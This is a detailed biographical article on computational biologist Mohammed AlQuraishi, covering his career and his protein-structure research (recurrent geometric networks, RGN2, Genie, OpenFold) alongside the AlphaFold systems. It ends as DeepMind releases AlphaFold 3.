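# Mohammed AlQuraishi: career, research and public views

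## Education, early companies and academic posts

Mohammed AlQuraishi is a computational biologist at Columbia University in New York. He builds machine learning models of proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. His main subject is protein structure prediction, which means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small units that make up the chain. As a fellow at Harvard Medical School, he built an end-to-end differentiable model that learned protein structure from data, the first of its kind according to his official Columbia faculty biography. In such a model, training adjusts every step from input to output together, based on the error in the final output. In 2021 he co-founded OpenFold, a project that rebuilds AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's series of structure prediction systems, with public code, training data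 and model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a trained model).

His wider reputation owes at least as much to his blog. In 2018 he attended CASP13, that year's round of the field's blind test, as a competitor and a panellist on deep learning. He then wrote *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, an essay on DeepMind's first win there. Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he complained that the earlier essay had brought him "an entirely undeserved amount of attention" and had made him spokesperson for a field too big and diverse for him to represent. He named eight colleagues, ranging from newcomers to established figures, whom he considered at least as capable.

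### Santa Clara, the start-ups and Wolfram

AlQuraishi told the newsletter Understanding AI that he grew up in Baghdad and came to the San Francisco Bay Area at 12 (*An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*). He came by way of Kuala Lumpur, according to Columbia University's notice welcoming him to its faculty.

He studied at Santa Clara University, in the same region, and meant to make a career in computing. Sources differ on his degrees. The earliest, Wolfram's *Mohammed AlQuraishi*, a short biography from the software company's 2003 summer school, lists bachelor's degrees in computer engineering and biology and a minor in mathematical logic. Columbia University's welcome notice lists the same two degrees, but its faculty page gives the subjects as biology, computer science and mathematics. According to *Working Toward a Virtual Cell* (2025), a feature on his laboratory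 from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, he graduated in computer science and then earned a second bachelor's degree in biology.

"Computer science" could easily be a loose name for "computer engineering". The mathematics degree is harder to explain, unless later accounts turned the minor in logic into a degree. The 2003 biography was written closest to the events, and a young graduate had little reason to omit a degree, so two degrees and a minor seems the safer count.

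AlQuraishi chose biology as his second subject because a few classes persuaded him that living cells, like computers, run on code. He told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that he was drawn to a code "in another language that nobody fully understands". His interest in this idea dates back to at least 2003, when Wolfram had him working on a "programmatic approach to biology" that treated genetic programs as another version of computer programs. He hoped this approach would make biology a quantitative, predictive science.

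Sources disagree on how many companies AlQuraishi founded. According to his Columbia University faculty page, he spent three years founding two start-ups in mobile computing before his academic career began. Columbia University's *Mohammed AlQuraishi, PhD*, from the cancer centre, and the Simons Foundation's *Mohammed AlQuraishi, Ph.D* use almost the same sentence, so the three pages count as one source. Applied Machine Learning Days' *Mohammed AlQuraishi*, a conference biography from his Harvard years, also gives three years, but three start-ups instead of two.

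Understanding AI reports that AlQuraishi founded an internet start-up in his junior year, the third of the four years of an American high school. In 2003, Wolfram also gave his junior year and described the product as software for wireless and small electronic devices. None of these biographies identifies the school company as one of the two companies in his official biographies, although its product sounds like mobile computing. They also don't name any company, date it or explain how it ended. Columbia University adds only that the dot-com boom of the early 2000s influenced him.

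AlQuraishi's project at the 2003 summer school concerned Turing machines, abstract computers in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols by fixed rules. He proposed to put several heads on one tape and treat them as simple agents that interfere with one another, starting with a one-dimensional tape, two states and two colours. He then spent a year and a half adding computational biology to Mathematica, Wolfram's program for technical computing, before going to Stanford for his doctorate, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter gives no years for the job, and his official biographies omit it. In 2012, in a talk to a supercomputing centre about what his research would need by 2017, he asked for easier access to Mathematica.

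### Stanford

AlQuraishi took a master's degree in statistics and a PhD in genetics at Stanford University. He submitted his dissertation, *Non-parametric energy potentials*, to the Department of Genetics in 2011. The library's record lists Harley McAdams as his primary adviser and Russ Altman, Gavin Sherlock and Arend Sidow as the other advisers. The dissertation is about how to infer the energies of interaction between atoms from experimental data alone, without assuming a theoretical formula for them, and how to use those energies to predict where proteins bind to DNA.

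According to Berkeley Lab, the US national laboratory whose computers he used, AlQuraishi found his central method in a Stanford statistics class on compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from very few measurements. Emmanuel Candès, one of the technique's founders, taught the class.

McAdams was a research professor of developmental biology, not genetics, and AlQuraishi seems to have stayed on with him for a while after his doctorate. Berkeley Lab's article on their 2011 paper describes AlQuraishi as a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's Developmental Biology Department. The official biographies omit this post and go from the doctorate to Harvard.

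### Harvard and the Laboratory of Systems Pharmacology

The exact date of AlQuraishi's move from Stanford University to Harvard University is uncertain. The earliest dated evidence is the title slide of his 2012 talk, *Present and Future Computing Requirements for Computational Prediction of Protein-DNA Binding*, which lists both universities. He gave the talk at a meeting held in Rockville, Maryland, on 11 and 12 September. He therefore had some Harvard affiliation about a year after his thesis, and he kept one until he left for Columbia in 2020. Columbia University Irving Medical Center places him at Harvard in the mid-2010s, but that passage is about his return to protein folding, the question that first drew him to biology, and does not necessarily date his arrival.

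He held two titles at Harvard Medical School: Departmental Fellow, in the Department of Systems Biology, and Fellow in Systems Pharmacology. "Fellow" often means a trainee in somebody else's laboratory. AlQuraishi's post was more independent than that, since Applied Machine Learning Days introduced him as a Departmental Fellow who ran a research group of his own. (The organisers also headed the page "Professor, Harvard", a promotion that the text underneath does not bear out.)

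The second title belongs to the Laboratory of Systems Pharmacology, led by the systems biologist Peter Sorger. Systems pharmacology studies how a drug affects the whole network of molecules in a cell, whereas older pharmacology tended to study one drug and one target. According to its abstract on the grant database Grantome, the laboratory's application to the US National Institutes of Health proposed a "measure-model approach" of measuring how cells respond to drugs, down to the single cell, then building mathematical models to predict the response. One aim was to work out why tumours respond differently to kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drug. Another was to combine machine learning on clinical records with a search, guided by molecular structure, for ways to reach "undruggable" targets.

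That abstract also gives the best clue to what the fellowship was. The applicants counted "2 independent postdoctoral fellows", along with 18 faculty members and two staff scientists, among the people who would supervise students and postdocs. They named nobody, so it is a guess that AlQuraishi was one of the two. The description fits him well, though, because he had a doctorate, people to supervise and his own research programme, but not a professorship.

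Harvard Medical School's *New Program Aims to Reinvent Science of Drug Discovery* announced the laboratory as one of four parts of a wider programme in therapeutic science. A $5 million capital grant helped pay for its new facility. The argument for doing this work in a university was that drug companies' timelines are too tight for open-ended questions, such as why a drug works in one patient and fails in another. The Harvard Program in Therapeutic Science's *About the Program* now puts the laboratory's size at 150 scientists, engineers and physicians. Its faculty hold their main appointments at hospitals and universities around Boston but share one workspace.

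Predicting protein shapes is relevant to drug research because a drug acts by binding to a molecule, usually a protein, and whether it binds depends on shape. According to Applied Machine Learning Days, AlQuraishi used his models of how molecules interact to study signalling inside human cells and how mutations rewire it in cancer.

### Columbia

AlQuraishi joined Columbia University as an assistant professor on 21 September 2020, according to the university's welcome notice (day and month) and faculty page (year). He also became a member of the Program for Mathematical Genomics, which the physicist Raul Rabadan set up in 2017 so that mathematicians, physicists, computer scientists and physicians could work together on biomedical problems.

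As of late 2026, he remains an assistant professor at Columbia University, which lists his title as Assistant Professor of Systems Biology (in Computer Science). NVIDIA's author page for him describes this as a joint appointment in computer science. He is also affiliated with Columbia's Center for Cancer Systems Therapeutics.

### Proteins, CASP and the three AlphaFolds

Every protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 types, folded into a particular shape. This shape, called the protein's structure, largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI uses the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin folds to form a small pocket that holds a molecule containing iron. The fit allows the iron to pick up and release oxygen, so myoglobin would lose this function if the pocket were flattened.

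Laboratories can easily read a protein's sequence, but determining its structure by experiment is slow. In the conventional method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the way the crystal scatters X-rays, which can take months or years for a difficult case. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, holds about 200,000. Computing the structure from the sequence would take far less work, but a protein chain can fold in so many ways that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

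Researchers can use evolutionary data to avoid the search. Related species carry related versions of the same protein, which can be lined up in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a grid in which each row is one protein and equivalent amino acids share a column. If the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, a mutation that puts a bulkier one at position 20 may spoil the fit unless a smaller one appears at position 75. Across a large family, columns 20 and 75 will therefore tend to change together, which is called co-evolution. A program can search the alignment for such linked columns, which suggest positions that lie close together in space, and enough of these pairs narrow down the protein's shape. The method is weaker for proteins with few known relatives, because a small alignment makes co-evolution hard to distinguish from noise.

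The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) is the field's test of which methods work. Every two years the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published, groups submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures. One common score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. The hardest category used to be free modelling, for proteins with previously unseen folds.

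DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in 2018. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a neural network that predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids in the chain, which then guided the construction of a full structure. The system came first in free modelling, ahead of the runner-up by what AlQuraishi called a "comfortable distance" in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. According to *AlphaFold*, an explainer from the protein-folding computer game Foldit, the system still relied heavily on co-evolution and often struggled with proteins that had very few relatives, and the problem remained far from solved.

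AlphaFold 2 was a much bigger advance, scoring above 90 for about two-thirds of the CASP targets in 2020. The organisers explained that the differences remaining above that score are small, about the size of the errors in the experiments themselves, as the International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14* reports. The targets were single proteins or parts of them. AlQuraishi told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that AlphaFold did less well on complexes of several proteins, larger assemblies and mutants. Its accuracy also varied. In 2022 the European Bioinformatics Institute estimated that about 80% of 214 million predicted structures were good enough for at least some uses, according to Understanding AI.

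AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and moved on to co-folding, predicting the joint structure of a protein and the molecules that bind to it, such as drugs, DNA or other proteins. This is much closer to what drug designers want to know. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website. DeepMind later released the weights, but only for non-commercial use.

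## Learning protein structure from data: research at Stanford and Harvard

AlQuraishi's research before Columbia was based on the view that a model given data and little theory can learn the rules that link a protein's sequence to its shape, and its shape to what it binds. He first tried this on proteins that bind DNA, then on signalling in cancer cells, and finally on protein folding.

### Binding energies from crystal structures

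Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off by binding to particular stretches of DNA. Humans have about 2,000 of them, and finding where each one binds takes slow laboratory work. To compute the binding sites instead, a researcher needs an energy potential, which is a table or formula that gives the energy of every possible interaction between the atoms involved.

Researchers usually derived energy potentials in one of two ways. A physical potential takes its mathematical form from theory and uses experiments to fit a few remaining numbers. A statistical potential is based on how often atoms lie close together in known structures. Suppose that one type of protein atom lies close to one type of DNA atom twice as often as it would by chance. The pair presumably attract each other, and the standard formula (minus the natural logarithm of observed over expected) gives an energy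 of about −0.69, in units set by the temperature. The weakness of this method is that it needs a theory of what random contacts would look like. In his thesis, *Non-parametric energy potentials*, AlQuraishi objected that such assumptions may be wrong and that some potentials had taken decades to develop.

With his adviser Harley McAdams, AlQuraishi improved existing statistical potentials by adding measured binding energies to the crystal structures and changing how the parameters were fitted. This made predictions of DNA binding sites up to 21% more accurate, according to the abstract reproduced in 3DNA's *Application of the mutate_bases program in inferring statistical protein-DNA potentials*. He also built a potential he called "de novo," which did not use the theory of random contacts.

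The method treats the binding energy between a protein and its DNA as the sum of the energies of their contacts. If they touch through three contacts of type A and one of type B, the binding energy is three times A's energy plus B's. The crystal structure gives the counts and a binding experiment gives the total, so each complex yields an equation whose unknowns are the contact energies. In their patent, *Apparatus and Method for Determining Microscale Interactions Based on Compressive Sensors*, McAdams and AlQuraishi (2015) sorted atoms into 37 DNA types and 27 protein types, and treated the same pair at different distances as different interactions. Ten distance ranges would make 9,990 unknown energies, but they had only 63 structures.

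Compressed sensing, a signal-recovery technique he had encountered in Emmanuel Candès's class, works when most of the unknowns are close to zero. The unknowns here are the energies of different kinds of contact, and most should be close to zero because only a few kinds, such as hydrogen bonds, matter much to binding. The method looks for energies that fit the measurements while keeping the sum of their absolute values small, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. In the best potential, only 3.29% of interaction types had a non-negligible energy. The structures also have to differ enough to act as separate measurements, and McAdams and AlQuraishi found little overlap between the structures' contact counts.

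They rarely needed absolute binding energies. They used a computer to replace each DNA base in a crystal structure with each of the three alternatives, and drew on data showing which base the protein prefers at that position. In statistical mechanics, a state's probability falls exponentially as its energy rises, so these preferences can be related to differences in binding energy.

Hules (2012), in *New Mathematical Method Reveals Where Genes Switch On or Off*, reported for Berkeley Lab that the predictions were about 90% accurate, against about 60% for the best rival computational methods. The biophysicist Vijay Pande gave the same figures in a commentary quoted in Nuit Blanche's *Catching an aha moment with compressive sensing* (2012). The gain was large, but it was measured on one family, the helix-turn-helix proteins, which the researchers chose partly because so many of their structures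 were available. McAdams told Hules that 90 structures instead of 63 would have improved the accuracy further. The work also took a great deal of computing, with an initial award of 1.88 million processor hours and another 1.72 million added within the year.

AlQuraishi removed the prescribed shape of the energy function, but the method still relied on some theory. It assumed that contact energies add up, that each DNA position acts independently and that few contacts matter.

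### Signalling networks in cancer

At Harvard he applied similar ideas to proteins that bind other proteins. Cells pass many signals through weak, brief contacts between a folded module on one protein and a short, floppy stretch of another. One common module, the SH2 domain, binds to places where an enzyme has attached a phosphate group to the amino acid tyrosine. A mutation in the module or the stretch it binds can break a contact or create a new one.

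AlQuraishi, Koytiger and colleagues, including Peter Sorger, modelled this network in *A multiscale statistical mechanical framework integrates biophysical and genomic data to assemble cancer networks*, published in Nature Genetics in 2014. They combined binding measurements and structures with tumour mutations from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of cancer genomes, and tested some predictions in the laboratory. Mutations in the proteins that carry the phosphate often created new interactions. Mutations in SH2 domains almost always destroyed interactions, sometimes all of a domain's and sometimes only a few. Mutations found in a single patient also seemed to matter as much as those found in many, which is a problem for the common practice of looking for cancer's causes among recurrent mutations.

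In *Biophysical prediction of protein–peptide interactions and signaling networks using machine learning*, published in Nature Methods in 2020, Cunningham, Koytiger, Sorger and AlQuraishi extended the approach to several families of binding module. Their model predicted binding better than earlier computational methods and than high-throughput laboratory assays, which are fast but noisy. It kept an explicit energy for each interaction, so a biologist could see why it predicted that two proteins would bind. AlQuraishi was evidently willing to build physics into a model where data were scarce, but he left much more to training in protein folding, where the Protein Data Bank offered many more examples.

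### The recurrent geometric network

By the late 2010s, structure prediction relied on a series of separate programs. One split the protein into parts, another searched for related structures, a third predicted contacts from co-evolution, and a simulation then tried out shapes until it found one with low energy. Specialists tuned each stage separately, and some of the programs ran to millions of lines of code. Computer vision and speech recognition had once worked similarly, until single networks trained from input to output replaced the separate stages. AlQuraishi (2019) set out to do the same for proteins in *End-to-End Differentiable Learning of Protein Structure*, with a model he called a recurrent geometric network (RGN).

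The RGN takes 41 numbers as input for each position in the chain. Twenty identify the amino acid. Another twenty form an evolutionary profile, which records how readily each of the 20 amino acids appears at that position in related proteins, and the last measures how informative the profile is. The profile is calculated separately for each column of an alignment of those proteins, so it doesn't show whether two positions, such as 20 and 75, always change together. The RGN therefore receives no co-evolutionary information.

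A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information from earlier items forward. The RGN runs one such network from the start of the protein chain to the end and another in reverse, then repeats this in a second layer. The result at each position can therefore depend on every other amino acid in the protein.

A protein's backbone has three atoms per amino acid, and its shape depends mostly on how far the chain twists around each bond. These twists are called torsion angles, and there are three per amino acid. For each position, the RGN computes a weighted average of 60 sets of three angles, which form a learned "alphabet". It averages the angles as points on a circle, so 179° and −179° average to 180° rather than zero.

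Torsion angles have a practical advantage over coordinates. The review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* points out that rotating a protein changes all its coordinates but none of its torsion angles. There are also fewer angles than coordinates to predict.

A geometric unit then calculates the backbone's coordinates one amino acid at a time. Bond lengths and the angles between neighbouring bonds stay fixed at standard values, so the last three atoms and the next torsion angle determine where the next atom goes. The drawback is that a small error in one torsion angle near the start rotates the rest of the chain and can move distant atoms a long way.

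**Error.** In training, the model compares its structure with the experimental one using the distance-based root mean square deviation (dRMSD). This is the root mean square difference between the predicted and true distances for all pairs of atoms:

dRMSD = √(sum of (predicted distance − true distance)² ÷ number of pairs)

If the true distances between three atoms are 3, 4 and 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) and the model predicts 3, 4 and 6, the differences are 0, 0 and 1. The mean of their squares is about 0.33, and the square root of that is about 0.58 Å.

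Because dRMSD uses only distances, the two structures do not need to be aligned first. But a mirror image has the same distances as the original, so the RGN sometimes produced a protein of the wrong handedness, which then had to be reflected to correct it.

Every step from profile to dRMSD is differentiable, so calculus can be used to work out how a slight change in any parameter would change the final error. Training passes the error back through the coordinates, the angles and the recurrent network, and adjusts all the parameters together. Results depended heavily on the random starting values, so AlQuraishi typically started eight models, restarted those that missed early targets and ended with two. Training took weeks to months.

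The review *3 = 1 + 2* agrees with his Columbia biography that the RGN was the first model of its kind.

### ProteinNet and the results on past targets

Such a model is hard to test fairly because proteins share ancestors. A protein in the test set may have a close relative in the training set, and the model can then score well by reproducing that relative's structure. CASP's blind targets avoid this problem, but CASP takes place only every two years.

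AlQuraishi built ProteinNet to recreate those conditions at any time. For each round from CASP7 to CASP12, it pairs the round's targets with a training set limited to sequences and structures that were public before the round began. It also includes separate validation proteins, so that researchers can tune a model without using the test targets. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he argued that shared datasets like this, along with released code, would let groups compare methods more often.

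He trained a separate RGN for each round and compared it with the best "servers", CASP's name for fully automatic entrants. The average errors in dRMSD were as follows (lower is better).

| Average dRMSD (Å) | CASP7 | CASP8 | CASP9 | CASP10 | CASP11 | CASP12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel folds, RGN | 9.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Novel folds, best server | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
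| Known folds, RGN | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Known folds, best server | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

On novel folds, the RGN tied with the best server once and beat it five times, including in the two latest rounds, when some competing servers used co-evolution. On known folds, where competing servers could use a related structure as a template, it trailed by 1.3 to 2.2 Å.

These wins depend a good deal on the measure. The paper's supplement also gives TM scores, which run from 0 to 1 and usually exceed 0.5 when two proteins share a fold. The RGN never came first on this measure. It averaged 0.25 to 0.36 on novel folds, and in CASP10 and CASP12 it fell below all five of the leading servers. On known folds it scored 0.43 to 0.50, while the best server scored 0.66 to 0.72. AlQuraishi suggested that TM scores give too little credit for a structure that is right in parts.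 He may be right, but no method was predicting novel folds well, and an average error of 9 Å is too large for designing a drug. He told Harvard's Jiang, in *Folding Revolution*, that the model was accurate to around 6 Å, while resolving a protein's full atomic structure requires an accuracy of 1 to 2 Å.

Two other results better show what the model had learned. AlQuraishi cut the known-fold targets into short fragments and checked whether predictions were more accurate where a good template (a similar known structure) existed. The best CASP predictions were, with template quality explaining about 44% of the variation in accuracy. For the RGN the figure was 6%, so it did about equally well with or without a template. When he plotted the network's internal states, proteins separated by how much of their chain formed helices or sheets, the two most common local patterns, although he had never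 given the model those labels.

However, the model was much less accurate than it could have been. Its error was barely lower on test proteins that were 90% identical to a training protein than on those that were 50% identical, although the closer match should make prediction much easier. AlQuraishi interpreted this as a sign of underfitting, meaning that the model had not learned all it could from its training data.

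The RGN's clearest advantage was speed. One graphics processor made 512 predictions for proteins of about 700 amino acids in 5.4 seconds, or roughly 10 milliseconds each, compared with hours or days for the older pipelines. AlQuraishi put the gain at six to seven orders of magnitude. All these timings exclude the search for related sequences, which the RGN also needs for its profile, so the gain for a newly sequenced protein would be much smaller.

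### The test at CASP13

AlQuraishi entered the RGN in CASP13 in 2018, his first time as a competitor, and it did poorly. He offered several explanations in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, calling them best guesses.

The main one was that the RGN used only single-column profiles, so it gained much less than co-evolution methods did from the growth of sequence databases. Those methods improved even where their code had not changed since the previous round.

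CASP's automatic checks rejected all of AlQuraishi's raw predictions because they contained physically impossible torsion angles. According to the 2019 paper, fixed bond lengths and angles "virtually" guarantee correct local structure, but they do not limit the torsion angles, and training had rewarded only a low dRMSD. To get his entries accepted, he ran them through Rosetta, an established modelling program, which altered the structures and, he conceded, "partly defeats the purpose of my method". For one target, his prediction matched the overall shape well but had poor local detail, and it scored 34 out of 100 on the global distance test. His model was also trained on data about two years old, though he doubted that this mattered much.

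The RGN already trailed the leaders at CASP12 by TM score, which, like CASP's own global distance test, requires lining up the predicted and experimental structures. The paper came out in April 2019, months after the CASP13 results, but its claim of state-of-the-art accuracy on novel folds rested on CASP rounds up to 2016.

AlphaFold took a different approach that year. Its network used co-evolution to predict a probability distribution for each distance. DeepMind turned these distributions into a smooth energy function specific to the protein, added a conventional physics-based term, and adjusted the chain step by step to minimize the energy. The network's training did not include that last stage, so AlphaFold was not end to end.

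AlQuraishi was already familiar with some of the ideas behind AlphaFold. Its energy function included a learned correction for the distances expected by chance, a problem he had worked on at Stanford, and he was surprised by how much the correction helped. He also noted that DeepMind had tried elaborate folding procedures before finding, halfway through CASP13, that simple downhill steps were enough. Much of the resistance to his own model had come from colleagues who thought a program had to sample many possible shapes, but AlphaFold also did without most of that sampling.

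He still saw a reason to work without co-evolution. A method that depends on a family of proteins reveals little about one member, such as a mutant, and nothing about a designed protein with no relatives. He thought the general fold problem might be solved within about five years, but that solving the single-sequence problem could take 20.

### AlphaFold 2 and RGN2

AlphaFold 2 adopted end-to-end training in 2020. Its network outputs the three-dimensional structure directly, and training uses the error in that structure to adjust every earlier step in the network. At CASP14, its median score on the global distance test was 87 for novel folds, up from 58.9 for the first AlphaFold.

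End-to-end training, the idea behind the RGN, accounts for only part of that jump. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) lists it as one of four features central to AlphaFold2's success. The others are attention, which lets any two amino acids exchange information directly, however far apart they are in the chain; the use of the full alignment of related sequences as input; and an equivariant structure module, in which rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. The review calls end-to-end training the "glue" that holds the other features together, because it stops the parts of the network from producing inconsistent answers. For example, three distances predicted separately may not form a possible triangle. The reasoning is sound, though AlQuraishi had a stake in it because the RGN was one of the few earlier models trained this way.

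AlphaFold 2 also lacks the RGN's most distinctive features. It has no recurrent network running along the chain, and it gives each amino acid its own position and orientation, so an error in one twist no longer displaces everything after it. Most importantly, it still uses the evolutionary information that the RGN was designed to do without, and a separate program still builds the alignment before the network runs.

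In a 2019 paper, AlQuraishi predicted that hybrids of deep learning and co-evolution, with physics-based refinement, would soon solve structure prediction. Within two years he was proved right about deep learning and co-evolution, but the physics turned out to be nearly unnecessary. AlphaFold 2 refines its structures inside the network, and according to *3 = 1 + 2*, the physics-based clean-up at the end made no significant difference to them. AlQuraishi remained convinced that the approach had further to go, and in *Differentiable Biology* (2021) he argued that its full impact on biology had yet to come.

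Predicting structure from a single sequence remained a problem. Bouatta and colleagues expected AlphaFold 2 to have trouble with mutations, designed proteins and proteins with few relatives, though they noted that it had scored 87 on the coronavirus protein Orf8 using only a few dozen related sequences.

*Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning*, published by Chowdhury, Bouatta, AlQuraishi and colleagues in Nature Biotechnology in 2022, describes RGN2, which predicts a protein's structure from its own sequence alone. RGN2 replaces the evolutionary profile with a protein language model, a network trained on huge numbers of unaligned sequences, partly by filling in hidden amino acids. This removes the alignment, the one step that AlphaFold 2 had left outside its network. On average, RGN2 beat AlphaFold 2 on "orphan" proteins, which have no known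 relatives, and on some classes of designed protein, while using up to a million times less computing time. The sequences that trained the language model still carry evolutionary information, so RGN2 did not learn folding from structures alone.

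## The Columbia laboratory and OpenFold

According to Columbia University, AlQuraishi's laboratory builds models that predict a protein's structure, its function and how it binds other molecules. It also runs such models across the proteome, all the proteins an organism makes, to study how proteins throughout the cell process signals together.

His grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Machine learning of biomolecular interactions and the human signaling networks they comprise*, joins the two. In the abstract, he proposed to model how proteins bind partners that the cell has chemically modified, and then to apply the models to human signalling as a whole. The phosphate tags in his Harvard work on cancer are one such modification. The long-term aim is a simulated cell, which he told Columbia University Irving Medical Center in February 2025 might be less than 15 years away.

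The laboratory also designs proteins that do not exist in nature. Its Genie models use diffusion. In training, random noise is gradually added to known protein structures, and a network learns to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new structure. *Out of Many, One* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced Genie 2, which can also build a protein around a motif, a fragment with a particular function, such as binding another molecule. A designer can give Genie 2 several motifs without specifying their relative positions, which makes it possible to design one protein with several binding partners.

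Lin and colleagues found that Genie 2 beat all known methods on how varied and novel its designs were and how plausibly a real chain could fold into them. These are computational measures, and a plausible backbone doesn't guarantee a working protein. The review *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026) notes that fixing only the backbone of an enzyme's active site can leave the side chains that carry out the reaction poorly placed. RFdiffusion3, a rival that works with individual atoms, has produced enzymes with activity measured in the laboratory.

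### What DeepMind left out

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code to run it, but not the training code or the alignments of related sequences it had computed from public databases for training. Outsiders could therefore predict structures but could not easily retrain the model for a new task. DeepMind itself retrained AlphaFold 2 on complexes of several proteins and got the best model of its day for predicting them.

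AlQuraishi started OpenFold in 2021 with Nazim Bouatta, his co-author on RGN2, and Gustaf Ahdritz. Understanding AI reports that on 22 June 2022 they released training code and the alignments for a first 400,000 proteins, a dataset that took four million hours of donated computing to produce. They had also wanted to give drug companies a model they could legally use, but this became unnecessary when DeepMind loosened AlphaFold 2's non-commercial licence.

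OpenFold uses exactly the same mathematics as AlphaFold 2, so either program can use the other's weights. The team rewrote the code in PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning framework, and made it three to five times faster for most proteins. On a single graphics processor (GPU), AlphaFold 2 crashes on proteins longer than about 2,500 amino acids, while OpenFold can handle more than 4,000. Meta soon used parts of OpenFold in ESMFold, its own structure predictor.

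### Retraining AlphaFold 2 from scratch

With the training code, the team could run experiments on how AlphaFold 2 learns. In *OpenFold* (Nature Methods, 2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues first trained a complete model to check that their copy was faithful. They used about 132,000 distinct experimental structures and 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had also trained partly on predictions, but the data for OpenFold's training "from scratch" still included a good deal of AlphaFold 2's own output.

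They tested OpenFold on nearly 200 recently determined structures from CAMEO, a service that continuously checks prediction methods. Their main score, lDDT, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction preserves the distances between nearby parts of the protein. OpenFold scored about 0.90, nearly the same as AlphaFold 2.

The full training run took about 50,000 GPU hours, or roughly 47 days on the team's 44 GPUs. But the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU hours, 3% of the total, and 95% in 2,500. Much of the later training improved fine detail, and the last stages mainly removed chemically impossible features such as overlapping atoms.

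Some early training runs got stuck at a score of 0.30 to 0.35 for thousands of steps. The cause seems to have been AlphaFold 2's training method, which capped the error for every protein in 90% of batches. When predictions were still very bad, the model therefore learned little from most batches. Ahdritz and colleagues instead capped the error for about 90% of the proteins within each batch. All 15 runs with the new rule converged quickly, and the final accuracy hardly changed.

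Since a day and a half of training was enough to produce a useful model, the team could train many more models on reduced data. A model trained on 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, 7.6% of the experimental set, scored above 0.81 after 7,000 training steps. One trained on the full set peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps, and one trained on only 1,000 chains still scored 0.64.

The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded from the comparison that AlphaFold 2's design is 100 times more data-efficient. That figure is rough, because the two scores come from different sets of proteins. Even so, when a model performs this well after training on 1,000 examples, much of its performance comes from its architecture.

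The team then reduced variety by removing whole families of shapes, using CATH, a catalogue that sorts protein structures, from broad to narrow, into classes, architectures and topologies. The table gives the average CAMEO score when they kept only some of the categories.

| Share of categories kept | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
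| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Training on half of the topologies barely lowered the model's score, but training on only 5% lowered it a lot. This hurt more than a shortage of examples did, since training on 2,000 chains from 5% of topologies gave a score of 0.567, compared with 0.64 for 1,000 chains picked at random. Ahdritz and colleagues call the model "somewhat indifferent" to the diversity of folds, which is a fair description of the results with more topologies but understates the drop with the fewest.

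In the harshest test, they trained one model almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both. The helix-trained model placed the strands of an unfamiliar sheet roughly where they belonged, though not precisely enough for software to recognise them as a sheet. Its training data included a few sheets, because the catalogue's "mainly helix" class contains some.

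### What the model learns, and in what order

The team also saved predictions throughout training, which showed that the model learns short stretches first and then how to put them together. After 1,000 steps, fragments of ten amino acids scored above 50 out of 100 on the global distance test, while whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000, the fragments scored about 90 and whole proteins about 70. In the finished model, the gap was ten points.

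During training, helices appeared before sheets, and the rarer local patterns came last. Sheets became recognisable only after the overall shape was nearly right, which seems to contradict the fragment scores. The discrepancy probably arises because the software that labels helices and sheets identifies them by their hydrogen bonds, which require more exact atom positions than a roughly correct fragment has. The order of learning is not evidence about the order in which a real protein folds in a cell.

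The results bear on whether AlphaFold 2 merely remembers structures. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist at Vanderbilt University, says in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that the model memorises proteins it has seen and uses them to predict similar ones. A model that depended on remembering whole folds should have failed badly on the categories missing from its training data, and OpenFold didn't. It seems to learn local links between patterns in the alignment and pieces of structure. But a score near 0.6 indicates only a rough prediction, and the experiments tested the architecture with little data. A model trained on all the data may still rely on memory for familiar proteins.

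AlphaFold 2 also relies heavily on the alignment. Early co-evolution methods found structural information in alignments without using any experimental structures. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore warn that AlphaFold 2 learns to predict structures from alignments rather than from sequences alone, and that nobody had shown its architecture would work without co-evolutionary information. This warning matters for OpenFold3 because drug molecules have no evolutionary history.

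### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 a week before OpenFold's paper appeared in May 2024. DeepMind had developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which got full access and the commercial rights. Everyone else could use the model only through a website that limited daily use.

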